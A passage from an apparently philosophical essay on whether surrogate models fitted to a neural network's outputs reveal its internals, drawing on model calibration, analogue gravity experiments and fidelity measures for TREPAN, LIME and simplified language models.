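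*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) reports a case closer to a surrogate, because both systems are models. The researchers generated data from one model of blood flow and fitted a simpler model to those data. The fuller model has an extra resistance, and making it larger made the simpler model's fitted resistance more biased. This is to be expected, because the simpler model's single resistance has to account for both resistances in the fuller model.

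### Adding a correction for the missing part

The usual remedy is to account for the model's error. Kennedy and O'Hagan add an unknown function δ(x) to the simulation to represent the difference between the simulation and reality, and estimate it together with the parameters. The model of the machine's work becomes βx + δ(x).

This improves predictions a good deal. O'Hagan reports that with measurements at efforts between 0 and 4, the corrected model predicts the work at an effort of 1.5 well, and improves with more data. But the correction doesn't recover the true efficiency. Li and Xiong quote average estimates of 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61, which are even lower than the uncorrected value, though the analysis assigns them more uncertainty.

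The efficiency β cannot be identified from the machine's behaviour, because any value of β fits perfectly if the correction is the true curve minus βx. This is true even if the behaviour is known exactly at every effort from 0 to 4.

Better estimates require information from outside the data, which in two studies came from knowing something about how the machine works. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the correction to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, roughly as someone who knew about friction would expect. This raised the estimate to about 0.64. Li and Xiong assumed only that the correction averages zero at efforts up to 1, where friction has little effect, and obtained 0.629.

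### Good predictions from wrong parameters

In O'Hagan's second example, predictions and parameter estimates move in opposite directions. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium does. Its true temperature at time t is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5), and the simulation predicts θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t). θ₁ is the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, and θ₂ controls the cooling. Each column of estimates comes from 91 measurements.

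| | Times 0.1 to 1 | Times 0.2 to 2 | Times 0.4 to 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial heating rate | 10.57 | 11.11 | 12.77 | 10 |
| Highest temperature | 19.42 | 14.75 | 11.85 | 12.17 |
| Time of highest temperature | 5.00 | 3.61 | 2.52 | 2.24 |

The temperature peaks at time 2.24, which only the longest set of measurements includes. That set gives the best prediction of the peak and the worst estimate of the heating rate. The shortest set gives the best estimate of the heating rate, but its prediction of the peak is too high by more than half.

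Fitting therefore licenses predictions of behaviour within the range of the data, as long as someone has checked how large the errors are there. Between efforts of 0.1 and 4, the simple machine's fitted line is off by at most 0.1 units of work. Fitting does not license predictions outside that range. The line is too high by 0.39 at an effort of 6 and by 1.3 at 10. There is a similar danger in oil production, where engineers fit models of underground reservoirs to past output to forecast future output. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) warns that fitting an inaccurate model to a large amount of field data can make the forecasts look more certain than they are.

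A fitted value does not by itself justify a claim about a part of the target, even when the parameter is named after that part. This supports Haar on outputs and Boge on parameters. The machine's three limiting values, 0.605, 0.565 and 0.529, are in effect three tunings of one model. β changes with the range, which is a sign that it doesn't measure a fixed property of the machine. A stable value would be better evidence, but it can also mislead. If friction took exactly a tenth of the work at every effort, the fitted β would be 0.585 on every range, and the fit would be perfect.

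### Is fitting a surrogate a calibration?

When the bank's analysts fitted their tree to the network's decisions on 10,000 applications, they were calibrating it in Kennedy and O'Hagan's sense. The term applies only loosely, because statisticians usually use it for simulations whose equations have some scientific basis. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) contrasts such mechanistic models with empirical, statistical ones, and a decision tree is empirical.

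The engineer had a counterpart for each component before she chose any scales, and once she had chosen them she had nothing left to adjust. If the circuit had then failed to behave like the mass, she would have known that something was wrong with the correspondence or with her components. The analysts had no counterparts to start from, so their fitting was not calibration in this sense. Their program selected which facts about an applicant to test, in what order, at what thresholds and with what verdicts, all to raise the tree's agreement with the network. High agreement shows that a tree of this size can imitate the network on these applications, but it cannot also confirm that the tree's tests correspond to the network's units, because no one proposed such a correspondence.

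The 40% threshold is therefore a tuning parameter. In the simple machine, β was defined independently of the fit, so its estimate could be right or wrong. Nobody has identified a quantity inside the network that the 40% would estimate.

One could try to treat it as a physical parameter, by supposing that the network really does switch at some debt share and that the tree measures where. The missing-friction problem then returns. Suppose the network rejects everyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and everyone who has missed two or more payments. An analyst fits a tree with a single test on the debt share. The 10,000 applications look like this:

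| Debt share | Applications | With two or more missed payments | Rejected by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 35% to 40% | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Over 40% | 4,000 | any number | 4,000 |

A tree that rejects applicants above 40% agrees with the network on 88% of applicants. It disagrees on the 1,200 whom the network rejects for missed payments alone. Lowering the threshold to 35% makes the tree correctly reject 700 of these applicants and wrongly reject 300 others, which raises agreement to 92%. At 30%, agreement falls to 90%. The best of these three thresholds is therefore 35%, although nothing in the network changes at that value. The lower threshold partly compensates for the tree's lack of a missed-payments test. Among applicants with clean payment records, the best threshold would be 40% again.

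Unlike scientists who study machines and lakes, analysts can run the network on as many inputs as they like and get outputs with no measurement noise. This lets them measure the surrogate's accuracy over a wider range of inputs. But the estimate of β stayed wrong even with unlimited data. Correcting it would have required a model of the right form, and a surrogate is deliberately simpler than the network. Some surrogates do have the right form. For example, when a small tanh network is fitted exactly to another and both are minimal, a theorem establishes the correspondence between their hidden units. A tree, a rule list or a weighted sum has the wrong form from the start.

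The argument from matching outputs to matching internals thus uses "calibration" in two senses, scaling and fitting. Its second premise, that what people learn from a calibrated stand-in carries over to the target, is plausible for scaling, where the parts already correspond. Its third premise, that fitting a surrogate is a calibration, is true only if "calibration" means fitting. In that sense, the second premise holds for outputs within the tested range but fails for internals.

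## What an inference from an analogue to its target needs besides calibration

An engineer who uses a circuit as an analogue of a machine calibrates it by determining how many volts in the circuit stand for a newton in the machine. To infer that the two will keep behaving alike when she tries something new, she also needs a reason to believe that they are alike in whatever produces the behaviour. Experiments on the circuit alone cannot provide that reason.

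### Three bases for an analogue model

Sterrett finds three kinds of basis in scientific practice for inferring from an analogue to its target. The most familiar is a shared equation. An engineer who times a circuit to learn a pendulum's period knows the equation for each system and knows that the two equations have the same form.

In 1868 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described a case where this basis fails. The flow of a frictionless, incompressible fluid whose particles do not rotate obeys the same equation as a steady electric current in a uniform conductor. In both, the flow at each point follows the slope of a quantity φ, which in the conductor is the voltage. φ satisfies ∇²φ = 0, which means that as much flows into any small region as flows out. A current in a metal sheet should therefore trace the path of water around an obstacle of the same shape, and often it does.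 But Helmholtz noted that in some situations the liquid is "torn asunder", which never happens with electricity or heat. A surface of separation forms inside the liquid, with fluid moving at different speeds on either side.

The difference comes from pressure, which drops where a fluid speeds up. If the water far from the obstacle is at rest and at atmospheric pressure, about 100,000 pascals, the frictionless theory gives a pressure of 100,000 − 500v² pascals where the water moves at v metres per second. This is negative above about 14 metres per second, and ∇²φ = 0 gives an infinite speed at a perfectly sharp edge. The current has no corresponding limit, so someone who knows only the shared equation cannot tell where it stops applying to the water. Sterrett adds that the analogy is safe in the many cases where the pressure is known to stay positive, but a modeller has to know which cases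 those are.

Another basis for the inference is that the analogue and target share the relevant characteristics. The physicist Ernst Mach reasoned this way from sound to light about the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when its source and an observer move towards or away from each other. The size of the change depends on their relative speed as a fraction of the wave's speed. A source must approach at about 17 metres per second to raise the pitch of a sound by 5%, but at roughly 15,000 kilometres per second to raise the frequency of light by as much, so Mach experimented on sound. He argued that the effect follows from a few properties that light also has: the wave travels at a finite speed, repeats in space and time, and adds to other waves. He did not need to assume that light travels through a medium as sound does, and his experiments counted against a rival view that the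 medium causes the effect. He still hesitated for years before extending his conclusion to light in print in 1878.

Sterrett's remaining basis is physical similarity, the matching of dimensionless numbers that the Lake Superior model relied on. The engineer William Froude used it in the 1870s to test model ships. For a ship, the Froude number uses the length of the hull instead of the depth of the water. A 4-metre model moving at 2 metres per second has the same Froude number as a 100-metre ship moving at 10. By Froude's law, the resistance from waves and eddies then grows with the cube of the length, so 8 newtons on the model means 125,000 newtons on the ship. A shipbuilder who knows which quantities matter can use this method without being able to write down the equation for the waves.

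Each of these bases for the inference requires the scientist to know something relevant about the target before running the experiment. Philosophers have argued at length over a case where that knowledge is in doubt.

### Sound near an acoustic horizon

In the mid-1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. Nobody has observed it. Larger black holes would emit colder radiation, and for the black holes that astronomers can detect, it would be millions of times colder than the cosmic microwave background. In 1981 William Unruh proposed looking for a similar effect in moving fluids.

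Sound travels through still water at about 1,500 metres per second. If water speeds up as it approaches a drain and exceeds that speed beyond some line, sound made beyond the line cannot get back upstream. The line is an acoustic horizon, which corresponds to a black hole's event horizon, from beyond which light cannot escape. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, where "dumb" means "mute".

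*The latest frontier in analogue gravity* (Field, 2021) compares the equation for sound in a moving fluid with the equation for a wave near a non-rotating black hole. An important coefficient in the fluid equation is c² − v², where c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. The corresponding coefficient for a black hole of mass M is c² − 2GM/r, where c is the speed of light, G is Newton's constant and r is the distance from the centre. The two match if the fluid flows inward at speed √(2GM/r) at each distance r, and both fall to zero at the horizon. With this flow, the equations and Hawking's derivation have the same form in both cases.

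This match holds only if the fluid has no viscosity or swirl, its density depends on pressure alone, and the sound waves are small and all travel at the same speed. Field writes that experiments so far have very rarely, if ever, met these conditions.

Hawking's calculation also has a weakness, called the trans-Planckian problem. The radiation stretches enormously as it leaves the horizon, so the calculation traces it back to wavelengths far below the Planck length, where physicists expect the theories Hawking used to break down. The calculation for fluids has the same weakness, since it involves sound waves shorter than the distance between atoms, which do not exist. But physicists understand atoms, while they have no established theory of what happens to spacetime at the Planck length. Unruh reasoned that if the effect survived in fluids despite the atoms, that would give some reason to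 trust Hawking's prediction. If the atoms always destroyed it, the prediction would look doubtful.

Several groups have since built such systems. Silke Weinfurtner and colleagues placed an obstacle in a channel of flowing water and sent long waves against the current. The fast water over the obstacle blocked the waves and converted them into short ones. The ratio between two of the wave amplitudes varied with frequency as Hawking's theory predicts for thermal emission. This was an analogue of a black hole's time-reverse, a region that waves cannot enter. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported a quantum version in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a very cold gas that flows like a fluid. He measured correlations between pairs of sound particles on opposite sides of the horizon, which no one could do for a black hole.

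### The argument that analogues can confirm Hawking radiation

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that such experiments could confirm that black holes radiate. Their reasoning, somewhat simplified, runs as follows:

1. A certain model describes the laboratory fluid well enough under certain conditions.
2. Another model, the one Hawking used, describes black holes well enough under corresponding conditions.
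3. The two models have the same mathematical form under those conditions.
4. We want to know how black holes behave under those conditions but cannot observe it.
5. We can put the fluid under the corresponding conditions, and it gives off the sound version of Hawking radiation.
6. So black holes give off Hawking radiation.

The Helmholtz case shows why the shared form in line 3 isn't enough. Two systems can obey the same equation up to a point and then behave differently because of something the equation leaves out. For black holes, the obvious candidate is the unknown physics at the Planck length. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg therefore add an argument from universality. An effect is universal if it occurs in systems made of quite different materials, and does so because the small-scale details don't affect it.

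Part of the support for universality is theoretical. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that, under certain conditions, Hawking radiation in both fluids and black holes is nearly independent of the physics at very short wavelengths. The rest of the support would come from experiments that find the effect in many different materials. The theoretical argument is open to question because one of its conditions is a preferred frame of reference at the shortest wavelengths. Such a frame would violate a basic symmetry of relativity, and conventional experiments have made that violation unlikely.

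### How much many analogues could add

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, put the argument into probabilities. On their Bayesian definition, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. They use four statements:

- X: physics at very short wavelengths does not significantly affect the radiation.
- M: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately.
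- A: the fluid model describes the laboratory system adequately.
- E: the experiment finds the radiation.

They assume that X makes both M and A more probable, and that A makes E more probable. It follows that, if X is neither certainly true nor certainly false, observing E raises the probability of A, which raises that of X, which raises that of M. Without X to link A and M, observing E would not change the probability of M, even though the two models share an equation.

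A numerical example illustrates the paper's result for many analogues. Suppose X has a probability of 0.6, M has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false, and each successful experiment in a new material is 1.9 times as likely if X is true. The factor of 1.9 and the gap of 0.8 between M's two probabilities come from an example in the paper.

| Materials in which the effect appears | Probability of M |
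|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 |

Most of the increase comes from the first three or four materials. The probability of M can never exceed m₁, its probability if X is true. The total increase is therefore at most (1 − x)(m₁ − m₀), where x is the initial probability of X and m₀ is the probability of M if X is false. Here the limit is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, which takes M from 0.58 to 0.90. Laboratory experiments can at most settle whether the effect is universal, and they provide no evidence about how likely Hawking's model is to fit black holes if it is universal.

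Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues also prove that, when X is more likely true than false, an experiment teaches physicists less about black holes the more confident they already are in their model of the laboratory system. Success in a well-understood condensate is hardly surprising, so it changes few opinions. They conclude that physicists would learn more from materials like superfluid helium-3, whose fundamental physics is less well known.

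### The circularity objection

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that the argument assumes what it sets out to show. Hawking's model implies that black holes radiate, so anyone who grants that the model describes black holes has already granted the radiation. The model combines quantum theory with curved spacetime in a way that has been tested only indirectly, and detecting Hawking radiation was supposed to be one of the better tests. On their view, dumb holes can confirm that anything the model accurately describes will radiate, but not that the model accurately describes real black holes.

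The Bayesian version assumes only that the model might be correct and that X bears on whether it is. Crowther and colleagues reply that this link between X and the model is what is in dispute, because drawing it means assuming that black holes probably belong with the fluids. They find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make physicists ever more certain about black holes without anyone ever looking at one. The limit on confirmation partly answers this complaint, but the argument still needs the 0.9 and the 0.1, which fluid experiments cannot supply.

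The philosopher Paul Bartha makes the same point with an example about coins in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she puts a heads-biased coin in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, she puts a tails-biased coin in each. She takes one box away, opens the other and tosses its coin, which lands heads. If the biased coins land on their favoured side 80% of the time, the probability that the missing box holds a heads-biased coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This inference about an unseen coin is sound, but only because we know that one person filled both boxes by the same rule. If two people had filled them independently, the toss would not change the probability for the missing coin.

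### Partial access to the target

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think that Crowther and colleagues' argument would also rule out inferences that scientists accept. In 1610 Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains because its patterns of light and dark resembled the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which no one had confirmed. Astronomers likewise draw conclusions about very distant stars from nearer ones. These inferences would fail if an untested assumption about an inaccessible target ruled out all confirmation.

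Nappo and Cangiotti base their own case on Mary Hesse's account of material analogy rather than on universality. Hesse's account sets three conditions. Scientists must be able to recognise the similarities without relying on the inference they want to draw. The similarities must be causally or explanatorily relevant to the predicted effect. And there must be no known difference that would undermine the analogy. Physicists already accept that black holes have stable horizons, that light has a maximum speed and travels roughly as a wave, and that unknown physics may intervene at very short wavelengths. Each of these facts has a counterpart in the fluid, and none depends on Hawking's calculation. Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that dumb holes give Hawking's prediction a little support, but not much, because the similarities are few and no one knows of a shared causal mechanism. They reject the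 advice to use poorly understood materials, because a physicist who doesn't understand a material cannot tell whether a signal in it is Hawking radiation or something else.

Bartha is also guardedly optimistic, especially about targets that scientists can partly inspect. His example is spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which motor neurons die. People develop it when the gene SMN1 is defective and a backup gene, SMN2, only partly makes up for the loss. Ordinary mice are a poor model because they have a single SMN gene and die as embryos if both copies are defective. Researchers therefore delete one copy and alter the other to resemble human SMN2. These mice survive and develop the disease, and studying them has helped researchers develop treatments for people. The researchers had to know which human gene was involved and build its counterpart into the mouse, and calibrating an ordinary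 mouse would not have achieved the same result.

These philosophers disagree about how much support a dumb hole can give to claims about black holes, but they all require some reason beyond a shared equation to connect the two systems. Crowther and colleagues are right that fluid experiments cannot provide that reason, though Galileo's case suggests that it need not be a direct test of the target. A neural network and its surrogate usually lack even a shared equation.

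### Surrogates as simulations

When the analysts finish fitting the loan tree, they have none of Sterrett's bases for an inference from it to the network. They did not derive the tree's tests from an equation that also governs the network. They have not identified which characteristics of the network produce its decisions, so they cannot check whether the tree shares them. They also have no list of quantities, like a ship's speed and length, that would have to match. They have only the tree's record of agreement with the network, which supports predictions about similar applications but not conclusions about the network's steps.

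Crowther and colleagues distinguish experiments, analogue experiments and simulations, and an output-fitted surrogate is a simulation in their sense. In an experiment, the system under study and the target are, according to current science, the same kind of thing for the purpose at hand. A pendulum and a circuit qualify if the question is about resonance. An analogue experiment is the same, except that no one can access the target to check. In a simulation, nobody supposes that the two systems are of the same kind, and the simulating system only produces output that people can translate into conclusions about the target.

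A simulation can still suggest what to look for. Bartha describes an analogy from physics that was used this way. Hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, and around 1870 some physicists suspected that the atom vibrates like a string, whose overtones are whole-number multiples of a single frequency. In 1871 George Stoney found that some of hydrogen's frequencies were 20, 27 and 32 times a single frequency, but many of the other multiples were missing. The idea was worth investigating but turned out to be wrong. Its supporters had guessed at the mechanism from a partial match in output, and nobody in 1871 could look inside an atom to check.

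Analysts can often look inside a network. If they have its weights, as the bank does for its own network and as anyone does for a model whose developer has published them, they can record and change any activation. They can then directly test the claim that the network computes an applicant's debt share before it considers missed payments, whereas physicists can only hope for an opportunity to test Hawking's model of black holes. Analysts can therefore look for the surrogate's missing basis. Matching outputs can't replace that search, and access to the weights isn't enough by itself, because someone still has to say which activations would count as the debt share.

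Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending inputs and receiving outputs. Its behaviour is more accessible than a black hole's, since they can test a surrogate's predictions on as many new inputs as the developer allows, but they cannot observe its internal steps. A bank that rents such a model can measure how well a decision tree predicts the model's decisions, but it has no direct way to check whether the model carries out the tree's tests internally.

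### What universality would have to mean for networks

A universality argument of the kind physicists use for black holes would not help explain a closed model's internals, even if it were sound. It concludes that small-scale details make no difference to the radiation. Anyone who accepts this can predict the radiation without knowing what spacetime is like at the Planck length, but for the same reason cannot learn what spacetime is like there by observing the radiation. In a network, the small-scale details are the hidden units. An argument that they make no difference to the output would justify using a surrogate to predict outputs, but would also imply that the outputs carry no information about the units.

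Drawing conclusions about internals requires showing that the internal steps stay the same while other things vary. Not all systems with the same outputs share the same internal steps, as the counting and difference networks for XOR show. The claim would therefore have to be that training on a certain kind of task reliably produces one particular mechanism. Researchers can test this by training networks separately and comparing them.

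Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues call an effect robust if it survives changes in the small-scale details of one type of system, and universal if it survives a change of type. For networks, robustness would mean that training leads to the same computational steps whatever the initial random weights and the order of the examples. Someone could then examine one network and draw conclusions about another of the same design. Inferring a network's steps from a surrogate's would require universality, because a decision tree is a different type of system and a different procedure produces it. The argument would have to show that fitting a tree to a network's outputs leads to the same steps as training the network did. Evidence that networks resemble one another would not establish that.

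Researchers would also need a reason to think that a closed model belongs to the class. Suppose they opened ten published loan-scoring networks and found the same internal step in each. This would be some evidence that a closed model with a similar design and similar training data contains the step too, much as the coin in one box is evidence about the coin in the other. By the same calculation as for black holes, opening more networks could raise the probability that the closed model contains the step only to what it would be if the researchers were certain that every network of the published kind contained it. To raise it further, they would need information about the closed model itself, such as how its developer built and trained it.

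## Surrogates fitted to a network's outputs and how their fidelity is measured

The argument from matching outputs to matching internals assumes that the surrogate and the network give the same outputs for the same inputs. Fitted surrogates almost never match the network exactly, so researchers report a fidelity score. Its meaning depends on how they fitted the surrogate, which inputs they used, and whether they compared final answers or the scores that determine them.

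### Growing a tree from a network's answers

An ordinary tree-building program learns from a fixed set of examples, and few of them are left by the time it reaches the lower branches. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this shortage with TREPAN, their program from the mid-1990s. It can make up new inputs and run the network on them whenever it needs more examples. It works as follows:

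1. Run the network on all the training examples and label each with the network's answer. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Find the leaf where another test could raise fidelity most. TREPAN scores each leaf as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network.
3. Choose the test that best separates the network's answers at that leaf. If fewer than 1,000 examples are available, make up more that satisfy all the tests higher up, and run the network on them.
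4. Leave a leaf alone once the network almost always gives the same answer there. Stop when the tree has 15 tests.

Suppose 40% of loan applicants reach one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 70% of the time. Multiplying each leaf's share of applicants by its rate of disagreement gives scores of 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second leaf. The tree's tests can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which keeps the tree short.

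TREPAN chooses each feature of its made-up inputs independently, using values from the training data, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as an applicant aged 25 who has spent 30 years in the same job. The tree then partly reflects the network's outputs for such applicants.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most 40 hidden units. They measured fidelity by the agreement rate on test examples.

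| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, so copying the network preserved some of what it had learned. But models with similar accuracy can still behave differently. On the promoter task, the tree was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the network, yet they disagreed on 14.3% of examples. The task has two possible answers, so exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. The tree must therefore have been right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all examples. The network was wrong on 9.4% in total,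 so the tree reproduced fewer than half of its mistakes.

### Fitting a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a local surrogate to altered copies of one input. It first describes the input by features that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent, such as the words in a review or patches of a photograph. It then removes random features from thousands of copies and fits a weighted sum g to the model's outputs f on them by minimising

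Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy and D is the distance between them. The factor π gives more weight to copies closer to the original. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. LIME also limits the number of features in the sum, for example to ten, so that someone can read it.

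To check LIME's explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models they could already read, which used at most ten words for any one review. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The students had learned which part of a picture the output depended on, but not how the classifier recognised snow.

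Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list further problems in *Which LIME should I trust?* The altered copies may poorly represent the model's behaviour near the input, and the explanation can change between runs of LIME because the random copies differ.

Surrogates remain common despite these problems. Knab and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers citing the LIME paper by January 2025, and they describe applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Engineers use surrogates mainly for speed. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* describes how they fit fast models to slow simulations, such as those of airflow, so they can try many designs. These surrogates are often as opaque as the simulations, so engineers may need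 a method like LIME to interpret them.

### A sum that stands in for a product

Suppose a network takes two numbers and outputs their product, x₁·x₂. Near the point (1, 1), raising either input slightly raises the product by about the same amount. A linear surrogate fitted to points close around (1, 1) therefore approaches

x₁ + x₂ − 1.

At (1.1, 1.1) the surrogate gives 1.20 and the network gives 1.21. At (3, 3) the surrogate gives 5 and the network gives 9. The network's output minus the surrogate's is always (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which is small when both inputs are near 1 and grows quickly as both move away from 1.

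The surrogate gives both inputs equal weight at (1, 1), as it should, and correctly predicts the effect of a small change in either. But it adds the inputs, whereas the network multiplies them. High local fidelity is no evidence that the network adds, and improving it would not expose the error, because any smooth function is close to a weighted sum over a small enough range of inputs.

A second surrogate, fitted around (3, 3), would be 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 9. Someone who compared the two would notice that the weight on each input had tripled, and might suspect that the inputs interact. They would have no reason to suspect this from either surrogate alone.

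### Agreement rate and R²

Fidelity has two common definitions. When outputs are categories, such as "approve" and "reject", researchers usually report the agreement rate, as for the loan tree. When outputs are numbers, they often report

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs).

R² is 1 if the two always agree. It is 0 if the surrogate does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output, and negative if it does worse. (Some researchers report squared correlation instead, which ignores differences of scale: a surrogate whose outputs were always half the network's would score a perfect 1.)

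Both measures depend on the inputs. When x₁ and x₂ vary independently and uniformly over a range centred on 1, the best linear fit to the product network is x₁ + x₂ − 1, whatever the width of the range. The fidelity of this surrogate, however, varies widely with that width.

| Range of each input | R² |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.998 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.86 |
| −1 to 3 | 0.60 |
| −2 to 4 | 0.40 |

The network and the surrogate are the same in every row, so a fidelity score is nearly meaningless without a description of the inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes complete fidelity, which holds over the whole space of possible inputs, from empirical fidelity, which is measured on a finite set of points. Almost all published scores measure empirical fidelity.

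Measured fidelity also depends on whether the comparison uses final answers or full scores. If the inputs stay between 0 and 2 and the network's owner approves any product of at least 1, the surrogate's decisions agree with the network's on 90% of inputs. If the cut-off is 3, agreement rises to 97%, though the surrogate now rejects every input except (2, 2). Few products reach 3, so a surrogate that rejects everything would agree with the network on nearly all inputs. R² is 0.86 in both cases, because changing the cut-off doesn't change the scores.

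The loan tree's 94% has the same ambiguity. If the bank's network approved 94% of applicants, a surrogate that approved everyone would also score 94%, without using any information about them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each class when the data is unbalanced. The surrogate that approves everyone would then score 100% on approvals and 0% on rejections.

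Checking only whether models' final answers are right can also miss a relationship that is visible in their scores. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared small language models with a much larger one. On two standard tests, HellaSwag and COPA, the small models answered no better than random guessing, yet their predictions correlated highly with the large model's.

### What a fidelity of 0.92 can leave out

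Eshbaugh used R² to measure how well a linear surrogate imitates a network. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92 for one network, which predicted medical insurance costs from facts about the insured person. Eshbaugh also used R² to compare the models' predictions with the true costs. It was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate.

The network's advantage over the simple linear model was 0.09, and the surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs. These figures measure different things, but they show that a surrogate that misses only a little of the variation can still lose the advantage that makes a network worth using. That loss matters to someone who hopes to learn from the surrogate why the network predicts well.

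In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. The linear surrogate's fidelity was only 0.29 in the lowest tenth and about 0.65 in both the middle and highest groups. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle group but more accurately in the highest. Fidelity was therefore about the same in these two groups even though the network had become less reliable in the highest.

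### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The low-income homes were out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs used for fitting. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied such inputs systematically in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They made each surrogate by simplifying one component of a small language model, rather than by fitting a tree or weighted sum. They left the rest of the model untouched, so the surrogate had a better chance than most of behaving like the original.

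In the main task, a model read a string of brackets and predicted the next closing bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the right answer is ")". The model had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The training strings used 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The model found the open bracket with an attention head, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with similar lists for earlier positions (the keys). The head then takes information mainly from the positions that match best.

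Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the head attend only to the single best match.

On strings with familiar bracket patterns, keeping as few as four directions left nearly 100% of the model's predictions unchanged. On patterns absent from training, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original. The single-best-match version stayed close to the original on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and this version did slightly better, which would make the original look more accurate than it was.

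The errors suggest that the reduced keys and queries still recorded coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough for familiar strings, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder ones. Friedman and colleagues note that they chose the directions and clusters from training strings, so including unfamiliar strings might have narrowed the gap. It might not have closed the gap, because a feature that accounts for little of the variation in a head's keys and queries can still be essential on rare inputs.

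Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One attention head seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, and simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in the unfamiliar languages. But agreement did not drop noticeably on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

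Later work has mostly turned this finding into advice about testing. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models train, recommends checking an explanation on inputs where the proposed mechanism would still work but easier shortcuts would fail. It also cites a 2022 finding that common faithfulness scores for explanations can mislead on unfamiliar inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes a test for surrogates that attackers fit to copy someone else's model. The test randomly switches off between 1% and 10% of a surrogate's units, thousands of times, and looks for disagreements among the resulting variants that a single fidelity score would hide. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues still consider it an open problem that a surrogate may reproduce a model's behaviour without sharing its mechanism.

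### Small language models that explain larger ones

The most favourable recent evidence comes from surrogates for large language models. Applying LIME to one input can take 1,000 queries, and explaining the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 inputs can cost over $100. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, 2025) instead ran LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, on a small open model and treated the results as explanations of the larger model.

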